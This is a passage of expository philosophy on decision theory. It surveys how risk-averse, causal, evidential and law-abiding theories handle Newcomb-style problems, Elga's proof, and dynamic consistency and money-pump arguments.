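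Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. Taking A then gives her a 75% chance of at least $50 and a 25% chance of $100. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², it is worth

$50 × 0.75² + $50 × 0.25² = $31.25

and so is taking B. The envelope is worth $40, so risk-averse CDT favours it.

Whether she should take the envelope depends on her beliefs. If she thinks the predictor is equally likely to have predicted either box, she should take the envelope only if her probability that it predicted the envelope is below about 77%. Above that, each box is likely enough to hold $50 that it is the better choice. If she keeps revising her beliefs as she deliberates, she ends up about 85% likely to take the envelope and 7% likely to take each box, and all three options are then equally good. Risk-averse CDT therefore permits taking the envelope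 but doesn't always require it. Solomon thinks this is all a causalist should want. The only reason to take the envelope regardless of one's attitude to risk is that people who take boxes usually end up with less than $40, and causalists already reject that kind of reasoning in Newcomb's problem.

Buchak's theory allows Allais's preferences and so gives up independence. The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld defended expected utility against such theories in the 1980s. He argued that someone who drops independence but keeps a complete ranking of her options will choose incoherently in a series of decisions. Solomon takes no side on whether this kind of risk aversion is rational. If it isn't, a causalist can say that people drawn to the envelope are making the same mistake that people make in Allais's problem.

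Risk aversion helps in some other unstable cases too. In an example from Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose pressing is worth 100 if he isn't a psychopath and −1,000 if he is. If he starts out 95% sure that he isn't one, pressing is worth 45 under ordinary CDT, so he should press, which most people find absurd. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², pressing is worth −7.25, so he should not press.

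This question makes no difference in Ahmed's variation on Death in Damascus, where the man can let an unpredictable coin choose his city. Once he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, he has a 50% chance of survival whether he picks a city himself or uses the coin. No attitude to risk could therefore favour the coin, though Ahmed thinks the man obviously should use it.

Risk aversion can't reconcile evidentialists and causalists over the original boxes either. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², taking one box is worth $810,000 to an evidentialist and taking both is worth $11,000. For a causalist, taking both is still worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, because the extra money is certain whatever is in the opaque box. An evidentialist would prefer both boxes only if she were so averse to risk that she used roughly the 66th power of *p* instead of its square.

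## Carrying a verdict from a plain bet to a Newcomb problem

Suppose an agent must bet for or against a scientific theory. She can't influence whether it is true, and the prize for being right is the same either way. It seems obvious that she should bet on whichever side she thinks more likely. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that if she bets on the theory, and evaluates a matching Newcomb problem in the same way with the same probabilities, there are some stakes at which she won't take both boxes. Elga is a causal decision theorist who finds both betting on the likelier side and taking both boxes at all stakes attractive.

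The proof generalises two of Ahmed's objections to CDT. One is based on the arm bet described earlier. *Causal Decision Theory is false* claims that CDT recommends a bet the agent is certain to lose over one she is certain to win. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, has the opposite intuition about this case and doesn't think it threatens CDT. The other objection is based on a bet on the laws of nature, and Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that CDT seems to go wrong in that case.

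### Two problems and one pair of acts

Let D be a deterministic theory, such as a version of Newtonian mechanics, which the agent thinks is probably true. In the first problem, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. She cares only about being right:

| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | 1 | 0 |
| Keep it down | 0 | 1 |

The second problem offers the same two acts but different prizes. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with the laws in D, guarantees that she will raise her hand. She gets $1,000,000 if H is true, and $1,000 for keeping her hand down:

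| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Keep it down | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is Newcomb's problem, with raising her hand in place of taking one box and the laws in D in place of the predictor. If D is true, the prediction is certain to be right, so she will raise her hand if H is true and keep it down if H is false. She can't influence the state of the world in 1900, so the usual argument for two-boxing applies.

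Elga's result covers every *suppositional* decision theory. In such a theory, the agent starts with her probabilities P, supposes that she does act A, and obtains new probabilities P_A. The value of A is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by P_A:

U(A) = Σ P_A(w) × v(w)

Here w ranges over complete ways the world might be, and v measures how good each one is. P_A must obey the usual rules of probability, give A a probability of 1, and be fully determined by P and A. Within those limits, theories can interpret supposition differently. In EDT, supposing A means conditioning on A. In Lewis's version of CDT, the agent conditions on A within each causal hypothesis K, then averages the results, weighted by her existing probabilities for the hypotheses.

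### The proof

The probabilities on the two suppositions look like this:

| | D and H | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

The zeros mark impossible combinations. If D and H are both true, she can't keep her hand down, and if D is true and H is false, she can't raise it.

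1. In the first problem, raising her hand wins with probability *a* and keeping it down wins with probability *d* + *f*. If she should endorse D, then *a* > *d* + *f*.
2. In the second problem, let the large prize be M and the small one T. Raising her hand is worth M(*a* + *b*) and keeping it down is worth M*d* + T. If she should keep it down for all positive M and T, however small T is compared with M, then *a* + *b* can't exceed *d*.
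3. So *a* ≤ *d* − *b*. With the first step, this gives *d* + *f* < *d* − *b*, and therefore *b* + *f* < 0. Probabilities can't be negative, so no suppositional theory gives both verdicts.

The second step works only if two-boxing is right at all stakes. If the stakes were always a million and a thousand dollars, a suppositional theory could recommend both endorsing D and two-boxing, but only if endorsing D were less than a tenth of a percentage point more likely to win than denying it. That wouldn't help an agent who is confident of D.

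To see where the two main theories fail, suppose that she is 90% sure of D, that she is equally likely to raise her hand or keep it down, and that her choice is no evidence about D. If D is false, the past and the laws allow either act, and H is 50% likely whatever she does.

| | Wins by endorsing D | Wins by denying D | Gets the million if she raises her hand | Gets the million if she keeps it down |
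|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 90% | 10% | 95% | 5% |
| CDT, holding the past fixed | 45% | 55% | 50% | 50% |

Under EDT she endorses D and takes one box. Under CDT she takes both boxes but denies D, even though she is 90% sure it is true. This follows from Lewis's account of counterfactuals. He held that if someone had acted differently, the past would have been the same until just before the act, when a small "miracle" would have broken the actual laws. There is a 45% chance that D is true and guarantees that she will raise her hand. In that case, keeping it down would have required a miracle, so D would have been false and her denial correct. Denying D therefore wins whenever endorsing it would, and also wins if D is false.

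Causalists want to hold both the past and the laws fixed, since an agent influences neither. Elga proves that no suppositional theory can do this if D is more than 50% likely. When the agent supposes that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is, so H must be at least as probable as D. When she supposes that she keeps it down, D can be true only if H is false, so not-H must be at least as probable as D. If neither supposition changes the probabilities of D and H, then D can be at most 50% likely, because the probabilities of H and not-H sum to 1. *Decision-making under determinism* explains that the past and the laws together settle what she does, so a theory can't hold both fixed and still vary the act.

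Some causalists would hold the laws fixed and let the distant past vary slightly. In the example, this gives the same figures as EDT and also recommends one-boxing. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, object that this only moves the difficulty. They imagine a scholar who is certain of determinism and must endorse or deny that the universe was once in a particular state, a claim she is nearly certain is true. If the past would have been different had she acted differently, she can do no worse by denying the claim, for the same reason that the other version of CDT favours denying D.

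### Do both problems start from the same probabilities?

The proof keeps the agent's probabilities and her method of supposing an act the same from the plain bet to the Newcomb problem, but her values differ between the two. Elga notes that an agent with the same probabilities and different values must be ignorant or mistaken about her own values in at least one of the problems, unless we use probabilities that leave her values out.

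Fusco tries to defend CDT by questioning whether the probabilities stay the same. Learning the prizes can change how likely the agent is to do each act, and therefore how likely she should think each prediction is. Two people might start with the same probabilities, face different prizes, and have different probabilities by the time they choose. Elga's proof rules out reaching both verdicts with the same final probabilities, but Fusco argues that it doesn't rule out reaching them from the same initial probabilities.

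In Fusco's example, a woman who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very reliable predictor has left her $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go. She has always stayed before, so she thinks it 75% likely that she will stay, and 75% likely that the predictor expected her to stay.

| | Predictor expected Hoboken | Predictor expected Secaucus | CDT value at the start |
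|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Hoboken | $10 | $0 | $7.50 |
| Go to Secaucus | $0 | $15 | $3.75 |

CDT's advice here depends on what she expects to do. Going to Secaucus is worth more than staying once she is over 40% sure that she will go. In Skyrms's version of CDT, she repeatedly raises the probability of any act worth more than the average of her options, weighted by their current probabilities. That average is about $6.56 at the start, and staying is worth more, so she becomes surer that she will stay, which makes staying look better still. She ends up certain that she will stay and find $10.

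In a second problem, another predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it expected her to stay, and she can collect $5 in Secaucus if she goes. Going is worth $5 more whatever the prediction was, so under CDT she goes. As she gets on the bus, she becomes nearly certain that the $20 isn't there. She started both problems 75% sure she would stay, but ended the first certain of staying and the second certain of going.

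If she faces both problems at once, she can't finish with two different sets of probabilities. Fusco replies that this is a new problem, with the prizes added together:

| | Predictors expected Hoboken | Predictors expected Secaucus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Hoboken | $30 | $0 |
| Go to Secaucus | $25 | $20 |

Neither act dominates the other, so a causalist has no prior commitment to either. At the start, going is worth $23.75 and staying is worth $22.50, so on Skyrms's theory she goes. If her initial probability of going had been below 20%, she would have stayed.

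Fusco dislikes this dependence on old habits and prefers a more permissive theory. Under this theory, an agent may choose any act that will look at least as good as the alternatives once she is nearly certain of doing it. In the first problem, she may go to Secaucus for $15 or stay in Hoboken for $10, so the theory does not require her to collect the larger sum.

A more serious difficulty is that the New Jersey problems don't contain the conflict that Elga found. At the starting probabilities, CDT already favours staying in the first problem, by $7.50 to $3.75, and going in the second, by $20 to $15. The agent can reach both verdicts without changing her probabilities. In Elga's problems she can't, and changing the probabilities of her acts doesn't seem to help. If she holds the past fixed, denying D is ten percentage points more likely to win than endorsing it, however sure she becomes that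 she will raise her hand. When she is 99% sure, for example, denying D wins with a probability of 99.1% and endorsing it with a probability of 89.1%.

Fusco also says that CDT favours two-boxing in Elga's second problem whatever the probabilities of the agent's acts. But Elga's proof applies to each set of probabilities separately. If a suppositional theory always recommends two-boxing, it never favours endorsing D, wherever deliberation ends. To reach both verdicts, the agent would have to change her method of supposing as well, holding the laws fixed when she bets on D and the past fixed when her prize depends on 1900. Fusco declines to say whether the laws or the past would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, but the answer seems to matter for this pair of problems.

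Elga considers letting the method of supposing vary between decisions, but points out that it is hard to know which method to use when one decision combines both kinds of prize. For example, the second problem could include a bet that also pays her some amount *k* for endorsing D if it is true or denying it if it is false. If she holds the past fixed throughout, she should not raise her hand, however large *k* is, but if she holds the laws fixed throughout, she should raise it even if *k* is zero, because of the million. Fusco thinks that she should weigh *k* against the $1,000. In the running example, she could do so by holding the laws fixed for the bet and the past fixed for the million. She should then raise her hand if *k* is above $1,250. But no single set of supposed probabilities can do both, so this would no longer be a suppositional theory.

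### Kment's unaffected facts

Kment keeps a single method of supposing and gives up two-boxing in cases like Elga's. Kment first questions the slogan that an agent should choose the act with the best effects. Suppose you and Mary each have a button, and the world will improve tomorrow if either of you presses yours today. You are certain that Mary will press hers this evening. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement, but you have no reason to do so because it will happen anyway.

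Kment thinks an act should be judged by its *real value*, which is how good things will be if you do the act and everything your decision doesn't causally affect stays as it is. In the button case, both acts have the same real value, because Mary presses her button and your decision doesn't affect that. An agent who doesn't know all the facts her decision doesn't affect should judge each act by her expectation of what a better-informed version of herself would think it was worth.

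If the unaffected facts rule an act out, though, it has no real value. This is why Kment evaluates each act A given ◇A, the claim that those facts leave it possible:

U(A) = expected real value of A, given ◇A

In the running example, there is a 45% chance that D is true and guarantees that she will raise her hand, a 45% chance that D is true and guarantees that she won't, and a 10% chance that D is false. To evaluate raising her hand, she sets aside the second possibility. Endorsing D then wins with probability 45/55, or about 82%. To evaluate keeping it down, she sets aside the first possibility, and denying D wins with probability 10/55, or about 18%. So she should endorse D. In the second problem, the same calculation gives her about a 91% chance of the million if she raises her hand and a 9% chance if she doesn't. Raising it is worth about $909,000 and keeping it down about $92,000, so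 she should take one box.

Kment doesn't think that an agent should always endorse the theory she finds more probable, either. Imagine that exactly one of three blackboards carries a true message about a deterministic theory L:

- There is a 60% chance that L is true and that the past and the laws guarantee that she will deny it.
- There is a 10% chance that L is true and that they guarantee that she will assert it.
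- There is a 30% chance that L is false, and that she has a 1/7 chance of asserting it.

She is 70% sure of L, and her choice is no evidence about whether it is true, so under EDT she should assert L because an assertion has a 70% chance of being correct. On Kment's theory, she should deny it. She can assert L only if the second or third message is true, and the third is three times as likely as the second, so on this theory an assertion has a 25% chance of being correct. She can deny L only if the first or third message is true, which gives a denial a one in three chance.

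Ahmed has defended a principle that forbids this denial. Under this principle, an agent choosing between two bets with the same prizes, on propositions she can't affect, should bet on the more probable proposition. Kment replies that the principle fails when one of the bets is on a proposition whose truth guarantees that she won't take that bet. He argues that she should instead compare how probable each proposition is on the assumption that she can bet on it.

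Kment treats the fact that an act is possible as relevant, but not the fact that the agent performs it. An evidentialist will find this strange. If the agent asserts L, that is evidence for the second message over the third, because she was certain to assert L under the second and had only a 1/7 chance of doing so under the third. The reason for the distinction is that an act has a real value only if it is possible, but here it leads her to deny a theory that she thinks is probably true.

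### Ignoring some outcomes and keeping the laws

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, give a formula for their rule that an agent should ignore outcomes that would break the laws of nature. For each act A, let X_A be the claim that the actual causal hypothesis is one of those she must ignore when evaluating A. Then:

U(A) = Σ P(K | not X_A) × u(A and K)

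For example, suppose Simone is 99% sure of a claim about the past and can bet on it. She wins a $10,000 car if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that if the claim is true, the past and the laws of nature guarantee that she won't bet. Ordinary CDT uses her 99% confidence and values the bet at nearly $9,900. Once she ignores the car, only a certain loss of $10 remains, so she should refuse.

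Sandgren and Williamson reject Joyce's view that someone in Simone's position isn't really making a decision. In one of their cases, the agent's act is settled whichever hypothesis is true. Barbara is nearly certain of a hypothesis on which the first of two acts loses $100, while Ian is nearly certain of one on which it wins $200. The second act pays nothing on either hypothesis. Barbara should choose the second act and Ian the first, but this can't follow from a theory on which neither faces a decision.

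This rule doesn't fix the plain bet on D. The agent there doesn't know what D implies about her hand, so she has no outcomes to ignore. Williamson and Sandgren therefore also propose letting her consider *impossible worlds*. When she supposes that she keeps her hand down, she can imagine a world with the same past and laws in which she keeps it down, even though they guarantee that she will raise it. The two zeros in Elga's proof then disappear. In the running example, D stays 90% likely and H stays 50% likely on either supposition. Endorsing D has a 90% chance of winning, and denying it has a 10% chance. In the second problem, keeping her hand down is worth $501,000 and raising it is worth $500,000, so she can both endorse D and take two boxes.

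A drawback is that nearly half of the probability under the supposition goes to situations that can't occur. Schwarz had earlier suggested something similar but worried about how to assign values to contradictory outcomes. Williamson and Sandgren answer that a world's value depends on which outcomes hold there, and that the nearest impossible worlds contain as few impossibilities as possible. This answer is enough to handle Elga's problems, where each impossible world still has a definite prize.

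Williamson and Sandgren also offer a way to avoid impossible worlds, by reading the bet as being about the actual world. If D is actually true, it remains true of the actual world even when the agent imagines another world where she acts differently and D is false. So she should endorse D if she thinks it likely. An opponent could insist that the bet is about whichever world would result from her act. They reply that this isn't a coherent decision, because her act would then affect which causal hypothesis was true.

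If the laws are held fixed, the rule about ignoring outcomes becomes essential. Suppose a physicist tells the agent that D, if true, guarantees that she won't endorse it. She is as confident of D as before, so under CDT with fixed laws she should still endorse it, even though she could be right only by breaking the laws. Under the combined theory, she ignores the outcome in which she endorses D and is right, so she denies D.

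Sandgren and Williamson discuss requiring certainty, high confidence or knowledge before an agent ignores an outcome, but don't choose between them. The choice changes what she does in Elga's second problem. If H is true, she is 90% sure that keeping her hand down would break the laws, and if H is false, she is 90% sure that raising it would. If she must be certain, she ignores nothing and takes both boxes. If 90% is enough, she compares $1,000,000 for raising her hand with $1,000 for keeping it down, and takes one box.

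Requiring certainty makes the advice oddly sensitive to small prizes. Suppose someone adds a one-cent bet on D to the second problem. The causal hypotheses must now specify whether D is true, because the bet's payoff depends on it. The agent is then certain that raising her hand would break the laws if D is true and H is false, and that keeping it down would break them if both are true. Once she ignores those two combinations, raising her hand is worth about $909,000 and keeping it down about $92,000, as on Kment's theory, so the one-cent bet turns her from a two-boxer into a one-boxer.

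## Dynamic consistency: plans made before learning which predictor acted

Elga's agent faces two problems with the same beliefs, whereas version 3 of the transfer principle concerns an agent who faces one problem at two times and receives news in between. Under this version, if she rationally settles on a policy before it is time to act, she should carry it out afterwards. An agent who expects to learn which predictor filled the boxes can plan for each possible answer in advance, so version 3 would let her decide every case while she is still unsure.

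### From keeping to plans to independence

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, proved that dynamic consistency and separability together imply independence. *Separability* is the requirement that a choice depend only on what is still possible, not on branches that did not occur. (Some authors call it consequentialism, though it has nothing to do with the ethical theory of that name.)

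Suppose the agent prefers lottery A to lottery B and faces a fair coin toss. On tails she gets a third lottery, C, and on heads she chooses between A and B.

1. If the coin lands heads, C is no longer possible. By separability, she should choose as if there had never been a coin, so she takes A.
2. Before the toss, she can plan on A or on B. Planning on A gives her a mixture of A with C, and planning on B gives her the same mixture of B with C.
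3. By dynamic consistency, she carries out the plan she rationally chose. She is going to take A, so she must prefer the mixture that contains A.

The same steps in reverse prove the other half of independence. The argument also requires that she value a plan by the lottery it would give her.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, derives independence and a form of the sure-thing principle from the requirement that an agent avoid consequences she could have predicted she would regret. Regret here means recognising a mistake, not suffering bad luck. Savage, who had at first shared Allais's preferences, compared them to the mistake of a man ordering a new car. The man adds a radio because $93.85 seems small next to the price of the car, then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

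People who violate independence may also lose money. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a scheme that works even on someone who foresees it, and Allais's hundred tickets can illustrate it. Suppose a woman owns a gamble that pays $2,500 if the draw is ticket 2 to 34 and nothing otherwise. She prefers this to a gamble that pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34, but she would rather have $2,400 for certain than a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. A trader tells her that if the draw is ticket 1 to 34, he will offer her $2,400 for her gamble before revealing the number. He will go away if she pays him $1 now. She knows she would accept the $2,400, so she sees no other way to keep the gamble she prefers. She pays the $1, although she could have kept the gamble for free by refusing both offers.

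*On The Independence Axiom* claims that people who violate independence can protect themselves by predicting their own later choices and planning around them. The trader's scheme is a counterexample, since the agent's prediction of her own later choice is what makes her pay the dollar.

Edward McClennen's *resolute choice*, which he developed in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), does protect her. A resolute agent picks the plan she likes best, taking every branch into account, and then carries it out even where she would otherwise have chosen differently. She keeps her dollar and later turns down the $2,400. This preserves dynamic consistency without independence, but it violates separability, because her reason for turning down the $2,400 involves 66 tickets that she already knows weren't drawn.

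*Money-Pump Arguments* objects to each way of making this precise. If she still prefers the $2,400 when the trader offers it, she is choosing against her own preference. If making the plan changed her preference, she avoids the trouble only by giving up the preferences that caused it. If making the plan removed her ability to accept, she had an option that wasn't part of the original problem. And if she cares about sticking to plans for their own sake, she is letting a past decision influence her after the reasons for it have gone. The last three objections seem right, but the first assumes that only her ranking of the remaining options matters, which a resolute agent denies.

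Hammond's theorem doesn't settle whether an agent facing a predictor will carry out her plans. In his decision trees, the probabilities of chance events are fixed in advance, so a later choice is never evidence about an earlier event. An expected-utility maximiser in such a tree will carry out her plans. In a Newcomb problem, an agent can have expected-utility preferences over lotteries and still abandon a plan, because her choice is evidence about something that has already happened.

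### Learning which predictor acted

Take the agent who thinks the forecaster and the coin are equally likely to have filled the opaque box. If she has to choose without knowing which one filled it, under EDT she takes one box, which is worth $700,000.

If she will know which predictor acted by the time she chooses, she can take one box if it was the forecaster and both if it was the coin, which raises her average payoff to $700,500. The information is worth $500 because half the time it lets her take the extra $1,000 without making the million any less likely.

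The table gives the value of each of her four policies, assuming that the forecaster predicts what she will do on hearing "forecaster". As before, *m* is her probability that the forecaster predicted one-boxing, given that the forecaster acted.

| If forecaster / if coin | EDT at any time, or CDT before the prediction | CDT after the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One box / one box | $700,000 | $250,000 + $500,000*m* |
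| One box / both | $700,500 | $250,500 + $500,000*m* |
| Both / one box | $300,500 | $250,500 + $500,000*m* |
| Both / both | $301,000 | $251,000 + $500,000*m* |

Under EDT she prefers the second policy regardless of when she makes her plan, and she carries it out when she learns which predictor acted. Under CDT she prefers it only before the prediction, while her policy can still influence what the forecaster does. After the prediction she prefers both boxes whichever predictor acted, so she keeps to plans made after the prediction but not to plans made before it. If the forecaster knows this about her, she averages $301,000, which is $399,500 less than her earlier plan would have brought.

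Learning which predictor acted can't lower the value of an EDT agent's best plan, because she can always ignore the news. This holds as long as her choice is no evidence about which predictor acted and the news doesn't change how well each predictor performs. If the probability *q* that the forecaster acted is above 1/800, the news is worth $1,000 × (1 − *q*), because she would otherwise leave the second box and can now take it if the forecaster didn't act. If *q* is below 1/800, the news is worth $799,000 × *q*, because she would otherwise take the second box and can now leave it if the forecaster acted. The news is worth the most, almost $999, when *q* is exactly 1/800.

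### Paying not to know

However, an agent who follows EDT may abandon her plan if she learns what is in the box. Suppose she knows that the forecaster acted, and she may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Whether she finds it full or empty, she will then take both boxes, since that gets her $1,000 more. But the forecaster probably foresaw this, so looking cuts her expected winnings from $900,000 to $101,000. As Wells points out, she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. Before looking, she would most like to take one box whatever she sees, but she knows she would not carry out that plan.

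If she is unsure whether the forecaster or the coin filled the box, she still prefers not to look inside, because looking would reduce her expected winnings from $700,000 to $301,000. She would pay to learn which of them filled it, but much less than she would pay to avoid learning what is in it.

Sometimes learning which predictor acted also tells her what is in the box, as when one candidate always fills it and the other never does. In the earlier version of that case, an EDT agent who stays ignorant takes one box and expects $900,000. If she is going to hear which predictor acted, she will take both boxes whichever it was, and should expect only $101,000. Unlike in the case of the forecaster and the coin, her choice here is evidence about which predictor acted, which is also why version 1 failed.

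Elga (2020) gives an example of this kind of avoidance in *Newcomb University*. Professor Evidentia, who follows EDT and wants to spare people pain, is about to fire a stun gun at a visitor, Ms. Neutra. Last week, a device predicted whether she would fire. It gave Neutra twenty shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't, and none if it predicted that she would. So Neutra's total is almost certainly one shock if Evidentia fires and twenty if she doesn't.

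Neutra remembers what happened last week and tries to tell Evidentia, who covers her ears. Whatever Neutra said, Evidentia would conclude that another shock was pointless and put the gun away, and the device would probably have foreseen that. Elga notes that under EDT, Evidentia should even inflict a small extra punishment if that would keep Neutra quiet. If the device is nearly infallible, the punishment could be as much as eighteen further shocks.

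An evidentialist might use the tickle defence and say that Evidentia could sense in herself whatever the device had detected. Elga also mentions that the audience may find it hard to set aside what Neutra knows. Another possibility is that the audience doubts the setup and suspects that the device is just a smoke detector. If Evidentia shared this suspicion, she would expect one shock in total if she fired and 20*q* shocks if she held fire, where *q* is her probability that the device is an infallible predictor. She should then put the gun away if *q* is below 5%.

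The play's first scene is also a problem for causalists. Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets that have scanned his brain. If an outlet predicted that he would touch it, it shocks him when he does and would shock him slightly harder if he didn't. If it predicted that he wouldn't, it would play a pleasant melody when he touched it. Touching is better in both cases, but he has never heard the melody. Elga thinks that the two scenes pose essentially the same problem and that our intuitions about at least one of them must be wrong.

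Wells thinks that another case counts against EDT alone. Someone tosses a fair coin and puts a cheque for $6,000 in a box if it lands heads, or an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Obviously she should take it for free. But a predictor who is 99% reliable has forecast whether she will buy it, and then set a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected her to take it for free, the light is on.
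- If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expected her to buy it, the light is off.
- Otherwise, the predictor tossed another coin to decide.

She may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Under EDT her options are worth roughly:

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Sees that the light is on | $2,900 | $2,700 |
| Sees that the light is off | −$3,700 | −$3,900 |
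| Doesn't look | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

If she looks, she will buy the box whatever she sees. That preference doesn't carry over to the case where she hasn't looked, because her choice is evidence about the light. The light is about 75% likely to be on if she takes the box for free and about 25% likely if she buys it. She therefore pays the $2,000, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent also takes the box for free, but looks first and gains $1,000 on average.

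In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers can say that one-boxers are richer because they find more money in the box. An evidentialist can't say anything similar here, since a fair coin decided the contents before the predictor arrived. She could say that she loses only because she can't commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells answers that causalists can't commit either, yet they do well. This is a good answer to someone who uses average returns to argue for one-boxing. An evidentialist who defends one-boxing in some other way could accept the loss as a consequence of caring about evidence.

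### Charging a causalist for a way out

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. The buyer and seller both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and he has no coin or other random device whose outcome she could not predict.

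Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of holding $3, so he loses 25 cents on average. Under EDT he buys nothing, but under CDT he values each box by his present beliefs about what it contains. At least one box must contain money, so his probabilities for the two boxes add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least 50% likely to hold $3. That box is worth at least $1.50, more than its $1 price, so he buys it, even though after paying he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

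A second scenario turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents, without having tried to predict whether the buyer will accept. He knows that on Tuesday he would buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. Like the woman with the lottery gamble, he pays to avoid a choice he expects to make badly, though he could have kept all his money by refusing on both days.

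The seller needs very little accuracy, though a causalist might object that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. If she is right 55% of the time about which box he will buy, she can profit by putting any amount between $2 and about $2.22 in the box she predicts he won't buy. People are predictable enough for this in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where one online program has won 61% more rounds than it has lost against human players. Letting the buyer toss a coin to choose a box doesn't necessarily protect him. Under CDT he never strictly prefers to toss it, and a seller who can see him tossing it could empty both boxes in response.

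Another reply is that plans made at different times often conflict for good reasons. A CDT agent abandons her plan to take one box because, once the prediction has been made, she has no influence over it. An EDT agent also abandons that plan once she sees the contents of the box, because her choice is then no longer evidence about them. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept both explanations but point out that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The prediction is already in the past on Monday, and the buyer learns nothing new about the boxes overnight. The only change is that he treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to predict on Monday and as a choice on Tuesday.

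The buyer could instead follow the policy he would have committed to on Monday. Whatever the boxes hold, refusing both offers is better than paying 20 cents, so he would avoid that certain loss. But he would still buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average.

If an agent follows the policy she would have chosen at her first decision, her later choices can depend on trivial earlier decisions. Suppose she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Under this rule, she takes one box. If she never had to decide about the peppermint, her first decision would come on Saturday, after the scan, and she would take both boxes.

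Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about a buyer who doesn't settle on exact probabilities. He might consider one set of probabilities that makes the first box probably empty and another that makes the second probably empty, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. He would then buy neither box, but he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the extra $1,000 is certain under every set. This keeps the dominance argument for two-boxing but gives up the single probability for each state that CDT's formula needs.

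### Plans a causalist can choose but not carry out

A causalist's ranking of plans can depend on which plan she expects to follow. Schwarz explores this in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* with a variant of Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance case. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. She can take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor infallibly foresees which of these she will choose, but not how the coin will land.

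Before she sees the contents, she must also bet on whether the predictor foresaw how many boxes she took. Betting that it did wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it didn't wins $75 or loses $25. Her plans pay these amounts, averaged over the coin where she tosses it:

| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on success | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on failure | $75 | $75 |
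| Both boxes, bet on success | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet on failure | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet on success | $75 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet on failure | $125 | $25 |

Under EDT she takes one box, bets on success and gets $125. A causalist who could choose a whole plan at once could not settle on this plan. If she did, she would be sure that the predictor expected one box, and would see that taking both boxes and betting on failure would pay $175. The only plan she can settle on is to toss the coin and bet on failure. She then thinks each prediction is equally likely, so her plan is worth $75, and no alternative is worth more.

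If she makes the two choices separately, she can get $125, which is $50 more than she would get if she controlled both at once. She takes one box, knowing that she will later bet on success. If she took both boxes instead, she would still bet on success afterwards and would probably lose the bet, so she has no reason to change her mind.

Schwarz explains that having the extra control is evidence against the opaque box being full. For any given contents, the coin plan does at least as well as taking one box and betting on success. Both are worth $125 if the opaque box is full. If it is empty, the coin plan is worth $25 and the other plan loses $75. But an agent who can choose only the coin plan has a 50% chance of a full box. Her hypothetical choice among plans and her actual choices at each stage are therefore made in different situations, where the predictions differ.

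Whether a causalist violates dynamic consistency depends on how we define it and on which version of CDT she follows. In *permissive* CDT, she may choose any option that is at least as good as the others on the assumption that she chooses it. In *best-equilibrium* CDT, she must choose the best of these. Schwarz considers four principles:

- DC1: If she could rationally choose a plan, she can rationally carry it out.
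- DC2: If a plan maximises expected utility, each of its acts does so once she has performed the earlier ones.
- DC3: If she could rationally choose a plan at the start, she can rationally choose the rest of it after doing the first part.
- DC4: If a plan maximises expected utility on the assumption that she follows it, each of its acts does so too, on the same assumption, after the earlier ones.

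| | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| DC1 | Holds, except perhaps in some unusual cases | Fails |
| DC2 | Fails | Fails |
| DC3 | Holds | Fails |
| DC4 | Holds under two assumptions | Holds under two assumptions |

The insurance case refutes DC1 for best-equilibrium CDT. Permissive CDT avoids this result because it also allows the agent to toss the coin and bet on failure when she faces the choices separately. DC2 fails because some plans look best only to an agent who doesn't expect to follow them. If the agent is sure she will take one box, the best plan is to take both and bet on failure. Once she has taken both, she expects the predictor to have foreseen it, and betting on failure looks like a mistake.

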